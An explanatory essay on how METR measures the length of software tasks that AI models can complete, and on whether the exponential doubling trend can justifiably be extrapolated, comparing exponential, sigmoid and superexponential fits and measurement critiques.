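# Extrapolating the trend in AI task length without a known mechanism

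## The task-length trend and the dispute over extending it

The METR time-horizon chart plots the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete against the systems' release dates. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests leading AI models as an outside party. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure behind the chart. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a quantity that doubles at a steady pace traces a straight line. The points for 12 leading models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to its o3 in 2025, lie close to such a line, with task length doubling about every seven months.

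Many readers have extended the trend line. At the same slope, it reaches month-long human tasks before the end of the decade. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors poring over the chart, and compares it to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of components on a microchip. Yet no accepted theory explains why task length should double, or why it should do so at a constant rate. How far anyone can justifiably extend the line without such a theory depends partly on what each point on the chart represents.

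### From timed tasks to a point on the chart

METR's 2025 paper used 170 tasks whose length it could measure. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data between formats and write a script that does it. The remaining seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. A program scores every task.

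People are then timed doing the tasks. For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, and on most of these tasks it paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. Its own staff did the one-step tasks. Together they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times). One very slow attempt distorts this average less than it would an ordinary mean. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks.

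A model on its own only produces text, so METR runs it in a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and read the results. Each model made about eight attempts at each task, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For graded tasks, it set the pass mark at human performance. The procedure has changed little since, though the suite has grown to 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements, lists six attempts per task.

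Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR summarises the decline with one S-shaped curve per model:

P = σ( β · (log h − log t) )

P is the probability that the model completes a given task, t is how long the task takes humans, and h is the model's time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the probability falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm (another base would only rescale β). With t taken from the human timings, a logistic regression finds the h and β that best fit the model's record of passes and failures, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%.

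The same two numbers determine every other success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% length. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and a model with a one-hour horizon has, on the curve, an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, though it is often mistaken for the chance of success on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third,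 and had mixed results on the rest.

With a value of h for each model, METR fits the line:

log h = a + b · d

Here d is the model's release date, counted in days from some starting day, a is the height of the line on that day, and b is its slope, the daily rise in log h. The paper also calls this slope β, but it is not the β of the success curve. Ordinary least squares finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. The horizon doubles when log h rises by log 2, so the doubling time is log 2 divided by b.

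Kwa and colleagues obtained a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. To calculate the interval, they randomly resampled the task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and recalculated the doubling time for each sample. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty about which tasks and attempts were sampled, but doesn't account for the possibility that models will improve at a different pace in the future.

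The slope of the trend is more certain than any single point on it. If METR had picked tasks that were too easy, every model's horizon would be too long, and the whole line would shift upwards without tilting much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from five hours to 66. David Rein of METR has insisted that the group means it literally when it warns that the measurement is "extremely noisy" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

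### One extrapolation by hand

The paper's target is a horizon of 167 hours, about one month of human work. One reason for this target is that new employees start to become productive after about that long, so a system with such a horizon might learn the background to a job as a new hire does.

If a model released on 1 March 2025 has a horizon of exactly one hour, reaching the target of 167 hours takes log₂(167), or about 7.38, doublings. At 207 days each, that is 1,528 days, which gives a date in early May 2029. Kwa and colleagues, who extend the fitted line instead of starting from one model, also arrive at the middle of 2029.

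With a doubling time of 100 days and everything else unchanged, the same 7.38 doublings take 738 days, and the month-long horizon arrives in March 2027, more than two years sooner. Two recent estimates make this shorter doubling time plausible. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, against 210 historically. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised data, interprets the data as a tenfold rise per year, which works out to one doubling every 110 days.

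An error in the starting point changes the forecast date far less than an error in the doubling time. If the model's true horizon were 30 minutes, the forecast would need one extra doubling, which would add 207 days. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the date would be four years and two months later. Even within the confidence interval, the date ranges from July 2028, at 166 days per doubling, to January 2030, at 240 days.

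Kwa and colleagues give an 80% interval about two years wide for their forecast date. They add that the calculation leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which are "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". Resampling past data cannot measure this uncertainty, so a forecaster has to estimate it another way, and the obvious basis would be an understanding of what drives the trend.

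### What "no principled mechanism" means

The regression has one explanatory variable, the release date, but the passage of time does not itself improve models. Models improve because developers buy more chips, train for longer, find better algorithms and construct better practice tasks. All of these grew from 2019 to 2025, so the release date can stand in for them. It remains a good proxy as long as they keep growing and combining as they did before. If the supply of chips tightened, the formula would still predict the same doublings, because it depends only on the date.

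Bacteria in a flask of nutrient broth double at a regular interval because each cell splits in two at that interval. Each division also consumes nutrients, so a biologist who knows how much broth is in the flask can estimate when the doubling will stop. A mechanism, in this sense, is an account of what produces a trend, from which one can derive when the trend would change. METR's trend line is so far an empirical regularity, a pattern that has held in the data whether or not anyone can explain it.

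The trend in task length has several possible causes. Kwa and colleagues point out that the amount of calculation used to train the most impressive language models, known as compute, has grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2. They also discuss training that rewards models for successfully completing long sequences of actions, and the prospect that AI systems will speed up AI research. But listing these causes doesn't explain how many doublings of the horizon a tenfold increase in compute produces, or why the combined effect should be so steady.

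*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the horizon as depending on compute and algorithms, with progress in algorithms depending in turn on the compute available for experiments. Because compute and horizons have both grown at constant rates, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon. This has the form of a mechanism, since it specifies what would change the trend and by how much. The assumption about where better algorithms come from is contestable, as the paper acknowledges, and it rules out a runaway in which AI systems improve their own software without extra hardware.

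### Three claims that people run together

Much of the dispute over the chart is between people defending one claim and people attacking another. One claim is that the line will stay straight, meaning that task length will keep growing exponentially. Another is that the slope will hold, so that the doubling time in coming years will match the one fitted to past data. Two forecasters can both expect exponential growth and still disagree by two years about when AI will be able to do month-long tasks, because one fits the trend to every model since 2019 and the other only to recent ones. If the slope changes, the trend is no longer a single straight line, but forecasters can still extrapolate an exponential as long as the new stretch is also straight. They can't if the curve levels off.

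Even a perfectly straight trend would not establish that a long horizon means AI can automate real work. METR itself denies that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs. Its human timings come from people new to the material, its tasks are mostly software, and most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Being new to the material can make a large difference. On a handful of repairs to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, adds in a later note for METR that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth handing over to AI, and that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation.

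Outside critics make the same point. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects to social media posts that jump from software tasks to tasks in general, which the paper does not do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, that the real research tasks AI can manage are far shorter than extrapolations of the chart imply, and that the gap is widening. METR has also begun to test messier work. For its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

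All of these objections could be right even if the trend line stayed perfectly straight, because they concern what a 167-hour horizon would be worth to an employer. Extrapolating without a known mechanism is a problem for claims about the line's shape and slope, which determine whether and when the horizon on tasks like METR's will reach 167 hours.

### Where the disputants stand

People who extend the trend by default reason that a pattern that has lasted through more than eleven doublings, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, is more likely to continue than to break at any particular moment, whether or not anyone can explain it. Others expect the trend to flatten because its inputs cannot keep growing as they have. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending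 on compute. Some expect the trend to steepen. They argue that AI will speed up AI research, and that a system able to do any task a human expert can do would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. Others decline to forecast from the trend at all. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too contrived and the human sample too small and biased, and concludes that we can learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether the futures people read into it will occur.

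METR's staff have stood by the trend while putting a good deal of effort into telling readers what not to conclude from the chart. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a feature that also ran in The Indian Express, cites an MIT Technology Review article that called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Kwa and colleagues wrote that they believe the trend is robust. Nine months later, in a note mostly about the measure's limitations, Kwa still stood by the slope and the straight-line extrapolation, which he said reaches a month-long horizon in 2030.

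In the same note he calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", and grants that there is a good argument for growth eventually becoming faster than exponential. Nobody knows how much faster. Kwa notes that in the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changing the one parameter that controls how sharply the trend curves upwards can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

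## What the data points alone can show about the curve

If the data points followed a visible bend, a forecaster could fit a curve to them and extend it without knowing what caused the bend. METR considered several curves and chose a straight line.

### The case for two parameters

Kwa and colleagues fitted three curves to the horizons of their 12 frontier models. In the linear curve, the horizon grows by the same number of minutes every year. In the exponential curve, it doubles at a fixed interval, and in the hyperbolic curve, it reaches infinity at a finite date. The linear and hyperbolic curves fit poorly. The exponential curve accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the points (an R² of at least 0.96), and the exact figure varies slightly with the data and method used.

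They rejected more flexible curves for fear of overfitting. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can fit chance features of a small sample that later models will not repeat. One candidate was a double exponential, whose doubling time keeps shrinking. It can be made almost identical to a plain exponential, so it can always fit at least as well, and a slightly better fit would prove little. Another was a logistic curve, the most common sigmoid. Its early part also looks like an exponential, and because the data showed no sign of levelling off, they thought it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". They also considered random growth models that can diverge to infinity, of the kind David Roodman applied to the world economy, but these often have very wide uncertainties.

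METR calculates each horizon from task results alone and uses release dates only to plot the points. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian stress this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, where they call the exponential growth "entirely empirical". This counts in favour of the straight line, because the calculation does not force the horizons to fall on one.

The choice of models contributes a little to the correlation between task length and release date. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch and METR have usually kept only models that beat every earlier release. A series of records can only go up, so this selection guarantees some correlation.

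### What an R² of 0.96 leaves open

R² compares two sums:

R² = 1 − (squared gaps between the points and the line) / (squared gaps between the points and their average)

For the same scatter around the fitted line, R² rises with the range of the data. METR's data span a 3,300-fold increase in task length, or 11.7 doublings. If the points are spread evenly over that range, an R² of 0.96 means that a typical point is two-thirds of a doubling from the line, which is a factor of 1.6. The same scatter over only three doublings would give an R² of about 0.6.

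R² is even less useful for judging the slope at the end of the curve, which a forecast for the next few doublings depends on. If the log of the horizon had followed a noiseless parabola from GPT-2 to o3, the doubling time could have shrunk from two and a half years to three and a half months, and a straight line fitted to evenly spaced points would still have an R² of 0.96. A parabola whose doubling time instead grew from three and a half months to two and a half years would have the same R². Continuing at the final pace, o3's horizon of 110 minutes would reach a month of work in under two years on the first curve and in more than 16 years on the second.

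A large bend would be visible in a plot of the gaps between the data points and the fitted line, because the models in the middle of the series would all fall on one side of the line. Scatter can hide a smaller bend that is still enough to move a forecast by years, so it is more useful to compare the slopes of the older and newer parts of the series.

### Running the recent trend backwards

Kwa and colleagues checked an exploratory version of their chart, which covered nine frontier and near-frontier models from 2023 and 2024 and included no tasks shorter than a minute. Only two of the models dated from 2023, and the horizons spanned just five doublings. When the researchers dropped those two models, the doubling time fell to about three months. They concluded that no extrapolation from such data would be robust, and wrote the one-step tasks to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which fail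 almost all longer tasks.

The older models could now serve as a test of the newer trend. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 added, the trend without the one-step tasks has a doubling time of 172 days, compared with 207 for the whole series, and the team considers the difference within the margin of error. If two lines with these slopes meet at GPT-4, in March 2023, they differ by a factor of just under three at GPT-2, four years earlier. That is a small error for a forecast run backwards over about seven doublings.

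The check provides some evidence for the trend because the researchers had a recent trend before they had the old models' horizons, although the 172-day version includes two models added later. But a trend with wide error bars is hard to refute. The 2024 models' three-month doubling time would have failed the check, because extending it back over the same four years gives GPT-2 a horizon several hundred times too short. Either that faster pace was noise from a handful of models, or the slope changed in 2024.

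There is some evidence that progress has sped up. In METR's paper, o3 lies above the long-run line by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into a single scale of capability and found a break in April 2024. Progress on their scale rose from 0.352 to 0.689 points a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. They note that this resembles the possible shift from seven months to four in METR's doubling time. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both series are based largely on models from the same companies.

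A line with one break needs four parameters: two slopes, a height and the date of the break. Twelve models are enough to show that horizons have grown by a factor of thousands, but a forecast depends on the slope after the break. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models, from 2024 and 2025, to estimate that slope from, and they say their confidence in it is low.

There are also few tasks behind the data points. In December 2025 the LessWrong user shash42 argued in *How to game the METR plot* that people were drawing conclusions about the whole field from "just 14 samples". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the post's examples, passed almost 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. Its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. Replacing a few tasks in that range could have moved the point.

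With more data per period, researchers can test more directly whether the trend is straight. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had workers evaluate AI output on tasks from across the labour market. They fitted a straight line to the log of task length over time, then estimated each quarter separately, without assuming any shape for the trend. The separate estimates stayed reasonably close to the line, making this a second series in which the straight line holds up. METR's chart gains only one new record every few months, which is too little data for the same check. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues still prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, partly because the doubling time also depends on how steeply success falls with task length.

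### Why a ceiling stays hidden

Checks like these compare one part of the past with another, and a trend can pass all of them shortly before it levels off. The algebra of the logistic curve shows why. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, start from its standard equation. For a time horizon h it reads:

h′ = k · (1 − h/K) · h

Here h′ is the speed at which the horizon grows, K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the start. While h is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost 1 and the equation describes ordinary exponential growth. If E is the exponential that the curve follows at first, the solution is:

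h = E / (1 + E/K)

Multiplying out and rearranging gives a simpler relation:

h = E · (1 − h/K)

So the percentage by which the sigmoid falls short of the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the horizon is 10% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below. The halfway point is also the curve's inflection point, where the horizon grows fastest in minutes per year. The table below measures time in units of the original doubling time.

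| Time relative to the inflection | Horizon as a share of the ceiling | Exponential divided by sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 3 doubling times before | 11% | 1.1 |
| 1 doubling time before | 33% | 1.5 |
| At the inflection | 50% | 2 |
| 1 doubling time after | 67% | 3 |
| 3 doubling times after | 89% | 9 |

A twofold departure from the trend is hard to see on this chart. *How to game the METR plot* cites METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 of four hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The true value could therefore be 2.7 times lower or 4.2 times higher. Much of that error affects all models alike, so several models in a row below the line would still be a warning of a slowdown. But refitting the line after each release tilts it toward the new points, which hides part of the shortfall.

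The data points show that any ceiling must be higher than the longest horizon anyone has reliably measured. Early measurements of biological growth can give the same kind of lower bound. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) considers spheroids, small balls of cells whose growth slows as they get bigger. The first five days of measurements show only that the maximum size exceeds the sizes seen so far. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), measurements from the early and middle parts of the curve give an estimate of a population's ceiling, but with an extremely wide confidence region.

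Both results assume that the curve is logistic, and Sandberg and colleagues argue that a forecaster usually has no right to assume this. A logistic curve begins to slow from the start, so three noise-free points would be enough to calculate its ceiling. But Sandberg and colleagues construct other sigmoids that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, and only then begin to slow. Below that point, even infinitely many perfect measurements could not distinguish a low ceiling from one ten times higher. If a forecaster fits a logistic curve anyway, the estimated ceiling reflects the choice of curve, and Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

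Explosive growth can go undetected in the same way. Changing the minus sign in the equation to a plus, and K to a new constant M, gives h′ = k · (1 + h/M) · h, in which the growth rate rises as the horizon lengthens. Its solution is h = E / (1 − E/M), which becomes infinite when the matching exponential E reaches M. When the horizon reaches M, it is only twice as long as the exponential predicts, yet it will become infinite after E doubles once more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a theoretical study of faster-than-exponential growth, concludes more generally that outside the simplest models, nobody can tell from a process's returns over a finite period whether it will explode.

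### Four curves through the same points

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss tested how much this matters for METR's data. Moss replaced METR's two steps (estimating the horizons, then fitting a line to them) with one Bayesian model of the passes and failures. The model starts from a prior, a range of values considered plausible in advance, and uses the data to narrow it. It also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Because it works from the raw results, it avoids the curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

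Moss then tried four shapes for the rise in ability over time. All describe the log of the horizon, so "linear" here means METR's exponential. The dates are for 50% success, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

| Shape | Parameters | Reaches one month | Reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic, which keeps speeding up | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
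| Power law, which can bend either way | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating, with a ceiling | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss considers the longer threshold, 125 years of human work, as a possible requirement for the automated programmer in the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

Moss compared the fits using a leave-one-out score, which measures how much probability a model assigns to each observation when predicting it from the others. The scores of the four shapes differ by at most about six points, and their predicted probabilities match the actual success rates about equally well. Moss concludes that the data are not enough to distinguish exponential from superexponential growth, and that the choice between them depends on the forecaster's priors.

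The table is slightly more encouraging about near-term forecasts. The three rising curves reach the month-long horizon within ten months of each other, with overlapping intervals, so the choice between them matters little up to that point for someone confident that no ceiling is near. They separate later, and the quadratic reaches the 125-year mark more than two and a half years before the straight line. The saturating curve, which fits the past data just as well, diverges from all three much sooner.

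Two further results are consistent with the algebra of hidden ceilings and explosions. Moss fitted a power law that could bend downwards, but the fitted curve bent upwards, so within that family the data don't support slowing growth. However, a power law can only slow gradually across the whole series, whereas most of an S-curve's slowdown can come after the last point. Moss also tried a model in which ability becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior, so the data provided almost no information about it.

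METR replied in the comments under the post that Moss had left out the early models. The main analysis uses only METR's revised dataset, which doesn't go back to 2019. METR's commenter expected most of the alternatives to fit the earlier trend badly, and guessed that a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would fit best over the whole period. Moss then merged the old and new data and refitted all four shapes, which brought the scores closer together, to within about three points.

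That counts against METR's guess, but the refit also has a weakness. The models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) put a visible kink in the trend, and none of the four smooth curves fits it well. The curves may score alike partly because they all miss the kink. Moss thought that a line with a break around the time of OpenAI's o1 would suit METR's original chart better, but did not fit one. Moss also treats the human completion times as exactly known, and warns that this makes the intervals too narrow.

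### A sigmoid fitted in minutes

Moss found that a ceiling was compatible with the data, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, claimed that one was coming. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted a three-parameter logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared, which implied that growth was already slowing. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts how the next model released cast doubt on this forecast soon afterwards.

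They compared five curves by mean squared error, which is the squared gap between predicted and measured horizon, averaged over the AI models. Three of the five curves come from their own growth model, which multiplies progress in basic language models by progress in reasoning. The last column below gives the square root of the error, in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit optimises | Mean squared error | Square root, in minutes |
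|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Squared error in minutes | 27.37 | 5 |
| Two technologies, sigmoid | Probability of the task results | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in log minutes | 339.93 | 18 |
| Two technologies, spline (a flexible piecewise curve) | Probability of the task results | 511.80 | 23 |
| Two technologies, exponential | Probability of the task results | 2,874.67 | 54 |

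The single sigmoid has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is the only curve there that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising the error the table reports. METR's line minimises a different error and has one fewer parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for these reasons, and that they scored every curve on the same data they had fitted it to. A fairer comparison would include an exponential fitted in minutes, which they do not report.

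Fitting in minutes affects the result more than the extra parameter does. A curve that put GPT-2's horizon at 20 seconds instead of two would be wrong by a factor of ten, but the 0.3-minute gap would add only 0.09 to the sum of squares. A 10% miss on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds 188, about two thousand times as much. The winning sigmoid's typical error, five minutes, is longer than GPT-4's entire horizon. The older models therefore have almost no effect on the curve, and half a dozen models from December 2024 onwards almost entirely determine its three parameters.

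Running such a curve backwards shows the effect. A logistic curve with its inflection on 6 June 2025 that passes through 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 137 minutes for GPT-5 has a ceiling of about three and a half hours and doubles every 74 days in its early phase. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of six seconds, whereas METR measured about four minutes, and it gives GPT-2 a horizon of five millionths of a second. Measured in minutes, the curve misses GPT-4 by less than four minutes and GPT-2 by a thirtieth of a minute, so neither error has much effect on the fit.

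On a log scale, an error of a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. The curve would miss GPT-4 by more than five doublings and GPT-2 by nearly 19, and a slightly better fit to the latest models could not make up for that. A curve fitted on this scale would need slower early growth to match the years from 2019 to 2024. The steep rise of the 2025 models would then leave little room for an inflection in the middle of that year. A log scale also suits the error bars on horizons, which are multiplicative. In minutes, the newest models have by far the largest errors, so a fit in minutes gives the most weight to the points that METR knows least precisely.

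A forecaster could reasonably rely mostly on recent models, since the trend may have changed in 2024, but can do so by dropping the old points and staying on the log scale. Moss's main analysis comes close to this, and in it the saturating curve fits about as well as the others but no better. That supports Ge and colleagues' more modest claim that a plateau is a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth. In their abstract, they go further and say the data do not support exponential growth at all, and a later version of the paper is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

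The fitted date of the inflection is especially doubtful. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive moments, the estimated turning point was repeatedly close to the day of the forecast, and moved forward with it, until the real one arrived. They report the same pattern in sigmoid forecasts generally, along with very large uncertainty about the final level. A sigmoid fit would often put the inflection a few months before the newest data point even if the real one, if there is one, were still years away.

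## How much of the straight line comes from the way task length is measured

All these curves, straight or bent, are fitted to horizons measured in minutes of human work. If METR's method of converting passes and failures into minutes makes some gains look larger and others smaller, part of the trend's shape could come from the measurement rather than the models.

### Where the exponential enters

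METR's formula for success can be rewritten in terms of the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = α − β · log t

The new symbol α stands for β · log h. It is the model's ability score, and a model with a higher α does better on tasks of every length. Exam boards use scores of this kind to compare students who answered questions of different difficulty. At the horizon the odds are even, so the left side is zero, and therefore:

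log h = α / β

If β is the same for every model, the log of the horizon is the ability score in different units. A straight line on METR's chart then means that ability rises by the same amount every month. The growth becomes exponential only when α/β is converted into minutes. With the β of 0.86 from the earlier example, doubling the horizon multiplies a model's odds of success on every task by 1.8. If one model passes a task half the time, a model with twice the horizon passes it about 64% of the time. Saying that task length doubles every seven months is therefore equivalent to saying that the odds of success grow 1.8-fold in that time.

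METR fits a separate β for each model in its headline figures, so the relation is only approximate for those figures. But when METR tried a single β for all models in March 2026, the shared β predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than separate βs did.

Converting raw scores to time horizons can make a small gain look large. OpenAI's o3 passes about 66% of METR's original suite, GPT-5 about 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%. METR lists their original horizons as 94, 138 and 289 minutes. The horizon roughly triples with a gain of about nine percentage points, though someone who saw only the scores might think progress had nearly stopped.

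The score gain needed to double a model's horizon depends on how the task lengths are spaced. They range from one second to 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks are spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling contains about 6% of the suite, so a model has to gain about six percentage points to double its horizon.

The scores depend on how the task lengths are spaced. If the suite's task lengths were spaced at equal intervals from zero to 30 hours, and each model passed every task shorter than its horizon and failed every longer one, o3 would score 5% and Claude Opus 4.5 would score 16%. The score would triple along with the horizon, so the small gains in raw score are no more fundamental than the large gains in minutes.

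METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the models it tested did improve steadily, at least on its tasks.

It is harder to say how much capability a doubling adds. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 has one of about five. If capability were proportional to minutes, that upgrade would have added more capability than all earlier AI research. Differences between people suggest that it is not proportional. A mathematician may need minutes for a problem that would take a beginner weeks, yet few would conclude that the mathematician is thousands of times more capable. If the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty, a steady gain in ability, in people or AI, will look exponential when measured in minutes.

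There are also reasons to treat task length in minutes as a meaningful measure of progress. Harder tasks often consist of several easier ones, as a shopping trip consists of a drive, the shopping and a drive home, so length would naturally multiply from one level of difficulty to the next. Employers also pay for labour by the hour. Both readings fit the same data and, if the line stays straight, give the same date for a 167-hour horizon, but they differ on how dramatic the progress up to that date would be.

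### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log t with a function f that the data could shape:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = α − β · f(log t)

Here f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. It can flatten or steepen but never fall, and it is the same for every AI system. METR had earlier fitted a separate spline to each system instead, which did not improve on the logistic curve.

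The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In the flat part, a task can take people many times longer without being much harder for AI, so a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

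Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller model, which gives each task its own difficulty and allows for similarities within a family of tasks and between one AI system's repeated attempts at the same task. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of system-task pairs would have all passes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%, so eight attempts at a task provide much less information than eight independent trials.

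To test the models on unseen results, they then divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model on four groups and scored its predictions for the fifth, rotating through all five. Both of their models beat the straight-f version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement comes from AI systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. The fitted curves nearly coincide for the most capable systems, so the correction affects the middle of METR's chart much more than its recent end.

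Equal multiples of the horizon therefore don't always represent equal progress. But Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their ability scores, rescaled to fit METR's axis, matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), while their own corrected horizons matched less well. Their explanation is that ability estimates draw on tasks of every length, so one flat stretch has little effect on them. This evidence suggests that the straight line tracks rising ability well, even where the minutes on the axis are wrong.

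The more serious problem for a forecaster is that the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there is no data on f beyond that point. A month-long horizon, or 167 hours, is two and a half doublings further on. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relationship should continue for longer tasks, and they consider another unusually flat or steep stretch quite plausible. With ability rising at its usual pace, the horizon could shoot past a month if f is flat there, or almost stall if f is steep. So even a forecaster who is certain that ability will keep rising steadily can't calculate when the horizon will reach a month.

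A change in the type of task may also account for some of the apparent speed-up in 2024. METR's shortest tasks are single steps, while the longer ones are more like chains of steps that must all succeed. Raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 98% increases the chance of completing a 20-step chain from 36% to 67%. A model that improves at a constant rate would seem to improve faster once the longer tasks determine its score. This explanation fits the timing only loosely, because GPT-4 already had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, well beyond the single-step tasks.

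### Other curves through the same results

The trend does not depend on the logistic curve, though some critics suspected that the curve produced it. They could point out that a model's overall score and the list of task lengths are enough to reproduce its horizon closely, without any record of which tasks it passed. But the trend survives when a straight line replaces each model's S-curve, and when success at each length is estimated only from tasks of similar length. The second method gives wider error bars because each estimate uses fewer tasks.

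METR compared ways of fitting the success curve more systematically in March 2026, shortly after correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made the curves too shallow. It tried curves with thicker tails, a curve that never reaches 100%, and several methods that assume no particular formula, including a rolling average. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choice, the 50% horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two.

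| Source of error or choice | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Dropping tasks with public solutions | Mostly within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Noise in the task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |
| Capping task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% lower |
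| Correcting the fitting mistake | Up to 20% lower |

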